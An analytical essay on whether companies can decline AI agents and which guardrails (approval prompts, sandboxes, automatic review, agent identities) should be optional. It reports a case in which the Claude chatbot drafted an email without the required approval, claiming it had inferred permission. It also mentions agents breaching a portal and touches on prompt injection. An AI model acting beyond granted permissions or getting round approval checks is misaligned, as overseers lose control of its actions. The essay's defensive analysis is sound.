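Woollacott (2026) reports in *Microsoft’s business software practices under scrutiny by UK markets regulator* that the CMA already plans to examine how Microsoft bundles its software. The CMA will investigate further before acting on AI, to find out whether customers can freely choose the best AI tools and whether other providers can compete with Copilot on equal terms.

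If the CMA made it easier to connect a rival's agent to Word, companies that prefer that agent would benefit, but companies that want no agent at all would gain nothing. A rule against bundling Copilot could help both. Any such rule would come after the decision in February, too late for a company that has to deal with an agent this winter.

The CMA attributes Microsoft's strength in business software partly to the barriers customers face when they try to change supplier. A firm that depends on one vendor for email, files, security tools and staff accounts would find it hard to leave, and the vendor knows that. Keeping one of those services with another supplier can make a threat to leave more credible, but the firm then has to manage two products and check two sets of agent settings.

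### What the EU AI Act requires of organisations that use AI

Under the EU's AI Act, an organisation that uses an AI system in its work is a deployer. The Act's duties for deployers start at different times, and most have little to do with default settings.

| Duty of the deployer | Starting date | Does it help refuse a feature? |
|---|---|---|
| Do not use prohibited AI, such as most software that infers employees' emotions at work | 2 February 2025 | It obliges the organisation to keep such a feature off |
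| Take steps to ensure that staff understand the AI they use | 2 February 2025 | No |
| Disclose deepfakes and some AI-written text on matters of public interest | 2 August 2026 | No |
| Supervise and monitor high-risk AI, and keep its logs | Originally 2 August 2026; EU lawmakers agreed in May 2026 to postpone it to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment | Partly |

The European Commission has also proposed softening the duty on staff knowledge, so organisations should check its current wording. In any version, the duty concerns training staff to use an agent well and does not require the vendor to let an administrator remove it.

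The rules on high-risk AI come closest to a right to refuse. A provider must design a high-risk system so that the people supervising it can decide not to use it and can stop it safely. A deployer must suspend the system if it has reason to think that using it as instructed creates a serious risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

The Act reserves its high-risk category mainly for sensitive uses such as ranking job applicants or assessing creditworthiness. Most office agents fall outside it, normally including those that summarise meetings or fill in order forms. A vendor can state that its agent is not intended for sensitive uses. If a customer uses the agent to rank applicants anyway, the customer may take on the provider's legal duties, including the duty to make sure people can stop the system.

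## Whether safety guardrails should be optional

An organisation that keeps an agent, whether by choice or because neither the software nor the law lets it opt out, depends on the agent's guardrails. Most guardrails can be turned off, some by an employee and others only by an administrator. A few can be changed only by the vendor. A customer that wants the right to refuse an agent may also want the right to turn off its guardrails, but guardrails sometimes protect people outside the company.

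### How five guardrails work and who can loosen them

An approval prompt is the simplest guardrail. Before an action, the software shows the user what the agent is about to do and waits for an answer. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, originally required approval for every file change and every command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Many products also offer an "always allow" button that can permanently remove a prompt with one click.

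A permitted list names the websites or tools that an agent can use. Ordinary code checks each request against the list and blocks anything not on it, so a hostile web page cannot create an exception. Administrators control such a list for Copilot in Edge. In Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, they can allow only approved connectors and actions, as Microsoft's *Where do I govern my Copilot Studio agents?* explains.

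A sandboxed coding agent might be able to edit one project but not access the internet. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability.

Under automatic review, a second AI model checks what the agent is about to do. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes one such system, which works in five steps:

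1. The agent proposes an action, such as running a command.
2. Claude Code applies any rules that the user or company has written. It ignores "allow" rules so broad that they would let almost any command through.
3. If no rule settles the matter, a second model judges whether the action is irreversible, destructive or aimed at something outside the user's own environment.
4. If the action passes, it goes ahead. If not, the agent looks for a safer way or asks the user.
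5. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

An agent identity gives the agent its own entry in the company's directory, much like an employee's. Administrators can then use logs to see which agent did something and apply sign-in rules to each agent, but the identity alone doesn't prevent an agent from doing anything.

| Guardrail | What enforces it | Who can usually loosen it | Main weakness |
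|---|---|---|---|
| Approval prompt | The person using the agent | The user, unless an administrator has locked it | People approve without reading |
| Permitted list | Ordinary code | An administrator | A permitted site can still contain hostile text |
| Sandbox | The operating system or similar software | A developer or administrator, and in some coding tools the user | It takes work to set up and maintain |
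| Automatic review | A second AI model | The user or an administrator, by choosing another mode | The model misses some dangerous actions |
| Agent identity | The company's sign-in system | In Copilot Studio, only the vendor | It records actions but does not stop them |

### How five commercial agents ask for permission

Users cannot always tell which of these guardrails is protecting them. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) examined five agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in late May and early June 2026. They set up each agent with a new account on a clean system, looked through its menus and granted it a few permissions, such as access to a test Gmail account or a folder. They gave the agent tasks under each setting, such as "ask" or "allow", then withdrew the permissions and checked whether the agent had lost access.

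| Agent | What happened by default | What the user could not do |
|---|---|---|
| Claude chatbot | It asked, but sometimes approved an action without telling the user | Turn off these automatic approvals without blocking the tool |
| Claude Cowork, for work on a computer's files | It asked | Take folder access back from an earlier session |
| ChatGPT in chat mode | It asked before every action that needed permission | Approve actions in advance |
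| Codex, OpenAI's coding agent | It asked, with automatic review off | Use automatic review for some tools only |
| ChatGPT in agent mode | It acted without asking | Set any permission policy for its browser |

Michael and Roesner found no permissions to set for the remote browser that ChatGPT's agent mode controls, so they could not approve or refuse what it did. The agent opened Gmail freely, although ChatGPT's chat mode needed permission to use it. They tested the agents as individual users, so a business plan may give administrators controls that they did not see. An administrator who cannot find any should assume that the only choice is whether to allow agent mode at all.

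A subtler problem occurred with the Claude chatbot, which created an email draft without asking even though the setting for that action was "Needs approval". The browser's log marked the action as needing no approval. When the researchers asked why, Claude said it had inferred permission from their request. They reproduced the behaviour at least three times in June and July and reported it to Anthropic on 2 July. An unsent draft does little harm, but a user who selects "Needs approval" reasonably expects to be asked.

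Michael and Roesner also reviewed 21 research designs for letting users set an agent's permissions. They looked for three qualities: little effort for the user, precisely defined rules, and enforcement by something more predictable than an AI model. None had all three, although several had two. The commercial agents mostly offered either frequent prompts or an AI reviewer that the user could barely see or control. Vendors could probably do better, because some of the research designs turn a user's decision into a rule that ordinary code applies every time.

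The five agents come from only two companies, and both change their products often. Anthropic changed Claude Code's default within ten weeks of the tests.

### Current defaults for running without approval

A coding agent can run without asking its user for approval either in an automatic review mode, where a second model checks each action, or in a bypass mode, where nothing checks them.

| Tool | Default | Can an administrator forbid running without approval? |
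|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, on Pro, Max and Team plans | Automatic review ("auto mode"), for new sessions since 14 August 2026 | Yes, on Team plans, with separate settings for auto mode and bypass mode |
| Claude Code, on Enterprise plans | Asks for approval; Anthropic plans to make auto mode the default | Yes, with the same settings |
| Codex | Asks for approval, with automatic review off, as of June 2026 | Yes, by limiting which approval and sandbox modes staff can select |
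| Visual Studio Code | Asks before an agent runs most commands | Yes, with the ChatToolsAutoApprove policy |

The Team plan is for businesses, so some companies moved from prompts to automatic review without choosing to. Anthropic did not change the default where a company's administrator had already set one. In October, it scheduled the same change for most other Claude apps on these plans and promised to email Enterprise administrators before changing theirs. Enterprise administrators who prefer to keep prompts may want to set that default now.

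Administrators can turn off auto mode with the `disableAutoMode` setting and block bypass mode with `disableBypassPermissionsMode`. A company that turns off only auto mode could make its programmers less safe, because those who are tired of permission prompts may choose bypass mode instead.

The descriptions of the administrator controls for Codex and Visual Studio Code, and of Visual Studio Code's default, come from the vendors' 2025 documentation, so administrators should confirm them in the current version. A mode's name is also a poor guide to how much protection it gives. In a test that Anthropic commissioned, for example, prompt injections succeeded more often under Codex's automatic review than under Claude Code's.

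### The case for optional guardrails

Different work carries different risks, so a vendor that fixes the same limits for everyone will get them wrong for some customers. Michael and Roesner give the example of a rule that lets an agent send passport details only to recognised airlines. The rule would obstruct someone who books through a specialist travel agency, and would still be too loose for someone who never wants an agent to share a passport number. Similarly, a programmer testing an idea on a spare computer with no customer data may need few limits, while the team that runs a bank's payment system needs many.

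Customers also answer for their own systems, including under data protection law, so it is reasonable to let them decide how an agent works.

The best evidence for this side is how users respond to approval prompts. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of them. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so the high rate alone does not prove that users are careless. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for whole tasks, which suggests that they read larger, less frequent requests more closely.

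Anthropic then tested whether people notice danger. A research company recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through, it replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. (The command never ran, whatever the tester answered.)

| Who reviewed the command | Dangerous commands blocked, out of 1,053 | Share |
|---|---|---|
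| The testers | 143 | 13.6% |
| Auto mode | 937 | 89% |
| Either of them | 943 | 89.6% |

The last row follows from Anthropic's report that the testers blocked only six commands that auto mode allowed. Adding a human to the automatic review would therefore have made almost no difference. The testers also became less careful during a session, blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands early on but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

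The experiment probably exaggerates how careless people are at work, because the testers were not working on their own projects and lost nothing if a command deleted something. The comparison covers only dangerous commands, so it does not show how often auto mode blocks harmless ones. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, since it sells an agent that is more useful when it can work for hours without interruption. Even so, a sixfold difference is too large for these objections to explain away easily.

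Evidence from real use points in the same direction but is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

When approval prompts are the only guardrail, many people turn them off. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point used bypass mode or told the software to stop asking about commands. A quarter of interactive sessions began in bypass mode. The payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because repeated prompts were pushing its engineers towards bypassing the checks altogether. If a vendor made prompts compulsory, users would probably click more without becoming much safer.

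These figures are a good argument against compulsory prompts, but they do not support letting people work without a guardrail, because auto mode is itself a guardrail and performed much better than the testers did.

### The case for a fixed minimum

Guardrails often protect people other than the person who loosens them. Michael and Roesner cite two news reports from 2026 of harm to outsiders. In June, the journalist Brian Krebs reported that hackers had used Meta's AI support bot to seize people's Instagram accounts. In September, Axios reported that OpenAI's agents had breached an Australian portal during routine data collection. The owners of the accounts and the portal had no say in the agents' configuration.

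Within a company, too, one person can benefit from turning off a guardrail while others bear the harm. A programmer who turns off prompts finishes sooner. If the agent then deletes a customer database, the company pays for the recovery and the customers lose their records. At Anthropic, auto mode blocked an action that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of specialised processors. Whoever started that session had little reason to consider what other teams might lose.

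Research on defaults suggests that administrators leave many settings unchanged, so a vendor that ships a loose limit sets it for most of its customers. Small companies are especially likely to keep it because nobody there has the job of reviewing it.

Government security agencies have applied this reasoning to software in general. In April 2023, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), with partner agencies in the US and six other countries, published *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk*. The agencies ask vendors to make products "secure by default", meaning that the products resist common attacks without extra configuration or charge. Vendors have traditionally published "hardening guides" that explain how customers can make a product safer. The agencies want vendors to ship products in their safe state and instead publish a "loosening guide" that explains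 the risk of relaxing each protection.

Secure by default supports strict starting settings and a clear warning to anyone who changes them. It is sometimes cited as a reason to make guardrails compulsory, but it does not require that, since a guide to loosening the settings would be pointless if customers could not loosen them. Advocates of a fixed minimum need a further argument. The most convincing one is harm to outsiders, such as the customer's own clients, because a warning shown only to the customer does not protect them.

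Vendors also interpret "secure by default" loosely. Microsoft calls it a core security principle and turns on protection against prompt injection in Copilot Studio by default. But KBY Technologies' *Copilot Studio Entra Agent ID* reports that new agents also come with Work IQ, which connects them to a company's work data, and with permission to write as well as read, subject to the company's policies. An agent that could only read until someone allowed more would fit the principle better.

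A serious objection to a fixed minimum of safety guardrails is that vendors would choose it, and vendors make mistakes. ServiceNow's defaults let one agent recruit another, but customers could change them. If a vendor makes a bad limit permanent, nobody outside the company can correct it. A fixed minimum is therefore safest when customers can add stricter limits of their own.

### A test case: an agent that emails customers

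Agents that write to customers on their own are becoming easier to set up. Moore (2026), in *Delegate shared business processes to agents that are more persistent and proactive*, announced Copilot Studio agents with their own accounts, a memory, and triggers that start recurring work. These agents can have their own mailboxes, and one that also reads customer records has the "lethal trifecta" that makes data theft possible.

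Suppose a furniture shop uses an agent to answer emails about deliveries. The agent sends 200 emails a day, or 50,000 over 250 working days. One email in 1,000 contains a serious error, such as another customer's address, so without a guardrail the shop would send 50 such emails a year. In three-quarters of them, information goes to the wrong person. These figures are invented.

The shop could have a clerk approve every email or have a second model review them. It could also use a fixed rule that lets the agent write only to the address on the order it is handling and attach only documents from that order. The table uses the catch rates from Anthropic's experiment, with the rule assumed to stop every misdirected email.

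| Guardrail | Serious errors sent in a year | Staff time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | None |
| A clerk approves every email, at 30 seconds each | About 43 | 100 minutes a day |
| A second model reviews every email | About 6 | Only for the emails it blocks |
| The rule on recipients and attachments | About 13 | Some work to set it up |
| The rule and the second model | 1 or 2 | Set-up, and the blocked emails |

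Anthropic measured those rates on dangerous computer commands, and the rates for emails may differ. A clerk who knows the shop's customers would probably catch more than 13.6% of the errors, at least in the first hour. But the clerk would have to catch nearly nine in ten to match the second model at the assumed rate, and keep that up through 200 emails every day.

The case for letting organisations choose whether to use approval prompts is stronger, because no single vendor setting would suit both the shop and a medical clinic with 15 emails a day. The shop should be free to drop a check that takes more than eight hours a week and stops few errors. The clinic might sensibly keep the same check, because each message is more sensitive and the clerk would have time to read it.

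The rule on recipients, by contrast, barely hinders the shop's legitimate work, and it protects customers who do not know that an agent is handling their data. A sales manager might want to remove it so that the agent could also send offers to past customers. The manager would get the credit for any extra sales, while the customers would bear most of the harm from a leak. Someone who is responsible for customer data and has no sales target should therefore decide whether to remove the rule.

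Even so, the vendor could not sensibly make this rule compulsory. A hotel's agent may have to write to a guest's travel agency, and a builder's agent to several subcontractors. The vendor could require every emailing agent to have some limit on recipients and let each company set it. The vendor could also make sure that the agent cannot change that limit and that a record shows which agent sent each message.

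### Strict defaults with logged exceptions

One compromise is to start with strict limits and let a named person relax them for a stated purpose and period. The software records who made the exception, what it allows and when it ends. This adds accountability to CISA's idea of a loosening guide. In the furniture shop, the sales manager could request a two-week exception for a spring campaign, and the person responsible for customer data could grant or refuse it.

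Some guardrails in Claude Code's auto mode are not optional while the mode is on. A second model is designed never to approve certain actions, such as sending a company's code or passwords to an outside destination. Users who need such an action have to leave auto mode or carry it out themselves. Companies can add their own bans, which apply in auto mode even when an employee asks for the action. The extra step makes an accident less likely, but it restrains a determined employee only if the administrator has also blocked bypass mode.

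Exceptions tend to remain in place after they are no longer needed. In Michael and Roesner's tests, old Claude Cowork sessions kept their access to folders, and the researchers found no way to revoke it permanently within the app. Only six of the 21 research designs clearly let users change or revoke a permission later. An end date that the software enforces is therefore better than a promise to review the exception. Someone also has to read the log, which a small company may never do.

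### Administrator locks

Administrators can also lock a guardrail so that employees cannot change it, as with the Claude Code settings above. In Copilot Studio, an administrator can require the agents that staff build to use Microsoft's own sign-in, which makes the other sign-in options unavailable.

Postman's *Agent Mode Enterprise features* describes some guardrails that are optional and one that is automatic. Postman makes software for building and testing the connections between programs, and its agent is on for all users by default. Administrators can restrict the agent to certain people, and can block all MCP servers or allow only approved ones. Postman automatically removes passwords and access keys before sending data to an AI model. Removing personal data is a separate setting, which Postman warns may make the product slower and less useful. This division is sensible because an AI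 model may well need a customer's name but almost never needs a password.

For most companies, letting an administrator lock the guardrail settings works better than letting each user choose. The administrator can see the whole company's risk, and a bank and a design studio can still choose different settings. Locks do less to protect people outside the company, because an administrator can come under the same commercial pressure as a sales manager.

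A vendor can also disable a guardrail that a customer has deliberately turned on. Some companies had used Microsoft's Agent 365, a service for managing agents, to block dangerous agent behaviour. Microsoft warned that their rules would stop blocking on 1 July 2026, when it introduced a new system. Administrators had to define the rules again to resume blocking. Those who missed the notice lost the guardrail, just as others have lost their opt-outs when a vendor replaced a setting.

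### A control nobody can decline: Entra Agent ID

Copilot Studio now gives every new agent an Entra Agent ID, an identity in Microsoft's directory and sign-in service, Entra. Microsoft introduced the feature as an optional preview in November 2025. In March 2026, Microsoft's *Automatically create Entra agent identities for Copilot Studio agents (preview)* still described a setting that administrators turned on themselves. Microsoft then turned the feature on by default, and by June it was warning in *App registration, agent identities, and authentication for Copilot Studio* that the opt-out was temporary.

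KBY Technologies reported on 30 November that the opt-out had ended. It quoted Microsoft's list of new features, which dates the change to July 2026, and noted that another Microsoft page gives May. The June warning fits July better, since it still included opt-out instructions for administrators.

With the identity, sign-in logs show which agent acted, and administrators can see which connectors the agent can use. Each identity normally has a sponsor, the person responsible for the agent. Nobody in the customer's organisation, including its administrators, can sign in as the agent. If someone deletes the agent, Microsoft deletes the identity too.

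It makes sense to make this control mandatory because a register of agents is useful only if it is complete. If registration were optional, the missing agents would often be the ones nobody was monitoring. There are also too many agents to track by hand. Microsoft (2026) reports that companies registered more than 50 million in Agent 365 in about six months. Having an identity hardly restricts an agent's legitimate work, and a company that doesn't want agent identities can choose not to build agents in Copilot Studio.

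It does have some drawbacks. Each identity counts towards the customer's limit on directory entries, which is 50,000 by default and 300,000 for most customers that have verified their web domain. If a company reaches the limit, Copilot Studio cannot create new agents. Administrators also have to leave an unfamiliar Microsoft application enabled in their directory. KBY Technologies points out that someone tidying up the directory could disable it, which would stop the company from creating or copying agents.

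The agent's identity also gives administrators limited oversight. In June, Microsoft applied sign-in rules to the identity only when the agent ran in Teams. For agents elsewhere, administrators could see the permissions but could not use those rules to restrict them. The rules would probably not have covered the furniture shop's agent, although Microsoft's separate limits on connectors would still have applied. The identity also did not show permissions for MCP servers or for connectors that a company had built itself.

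Enforcement also costs extra. Entra Agent ID is available to every Entra customer, but applying sign-in rules to agents requires further licences, according to Microsoft. KBY Technologies adds that these rules do not work for companies that rely on Security defaults, Entra's free basic protection. A small company may therefore have a compulsory record of its agents and no affordable way to act on it. This conflicts with the secure-by-default principle that basic protection should not cost more. A vendor that makes a control compulsory because it protects everyone should include enforcement at no extra charge.

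Microsoft is less strict in other parts of Entra. Agent identities come from templates called blueprints. Redmond (2026), in *Microsoft to Allow Users to Create Agent Blueprints*, reported in October that Microsoft would add a setting that lets ordinary users create blueprints, and would turn it on by default. A company that wants only its IT department to create them has to opt out.

### Limits outside the agent's control: Execution Containers

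Microsoft Execution Containers are sandboxes for agents on Windows. Microsoft (2026) released an early preview for developers in June, and the full release followed in October. A developer or administrator lists the files and network addresses that an agent may use, and Windows blocks everything else while the agent runs.

*Microsoft Execution Containers* gives the example of a coding agent that updates a website. The agent can change the website's files and read the live server's settings, but it cannot change those settings. Even if the agent concludes that editing them is the fastest way to finish the job, Windows blocks the edit, because the limit does not depend on what the AI model decides. The agent also cannot grant itself more access, because it does not control the list of permissions.

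A Windows agent cannot opt out of its container, but its developer can release it without one or write a list of permissions so broad that it restricts little. According to Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows*, the company plans to let administrators manage the containers through Agent 365, and Windows will also be able to mark an agent's actions so that logs distinguish them from the user's. Until administrators have those controls, they should ask each agent's developer whether it uses a container and what the list permits.

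### Which limits to fix

Both sides of the argument should be able to agree that an agent must not be able to loosen its own guardrails, since no company needs it to do so for legitimate work. If an agent can edit its list of permitted sites, an attacker who succeeds with a prompt injection can make it add any site to the list.

Whether the other limits should be optional depends on who could get hurt if they are turned off and how much legitimate work they block. The table shows how these two factors apply to the guardrails in this section.

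| Limit | Who should be able to loosen it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The agent cannot change its own permissions | Nobody | Every other limit depends on it |
| A record shows which agent acted | Nobody | Outsiders and investigators need it, and it obstructs almost nothing |
| Passwords and keys do not leave the company | An administrator, for a logged exception | A leak can harm many people, but rare tasks need an exception |
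| The agent can reach only listed sites, tools and recipients | An administrator | The right list differs between companies |
| Some check precedes a risky action | An administrator, who can choose the kind of check | A prompt, a fixed rule or a second model may work best |
| A person approves each routine action | The team that does the work | Frequent prompts stop few errors |

A compulsory record reduces users' privacy, because a log of an agent's work also shows what its user was working on. A company should restrict who can read the log and delete old entries on a schedule. The log doesn't have to contain the full text of every email. The agent's name, the time, the action and the recipient are usually enough to find out what happened.

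Vendors could adopt the guardrails in the first two rows without taking any useful choice away from customers. Those in the remaining rows allow exceptions or alternatives, so they work only if the default is strict. The listed sites, the ban on sending passwords and some check before risky actions should be in place even if a company never opens the settings page.
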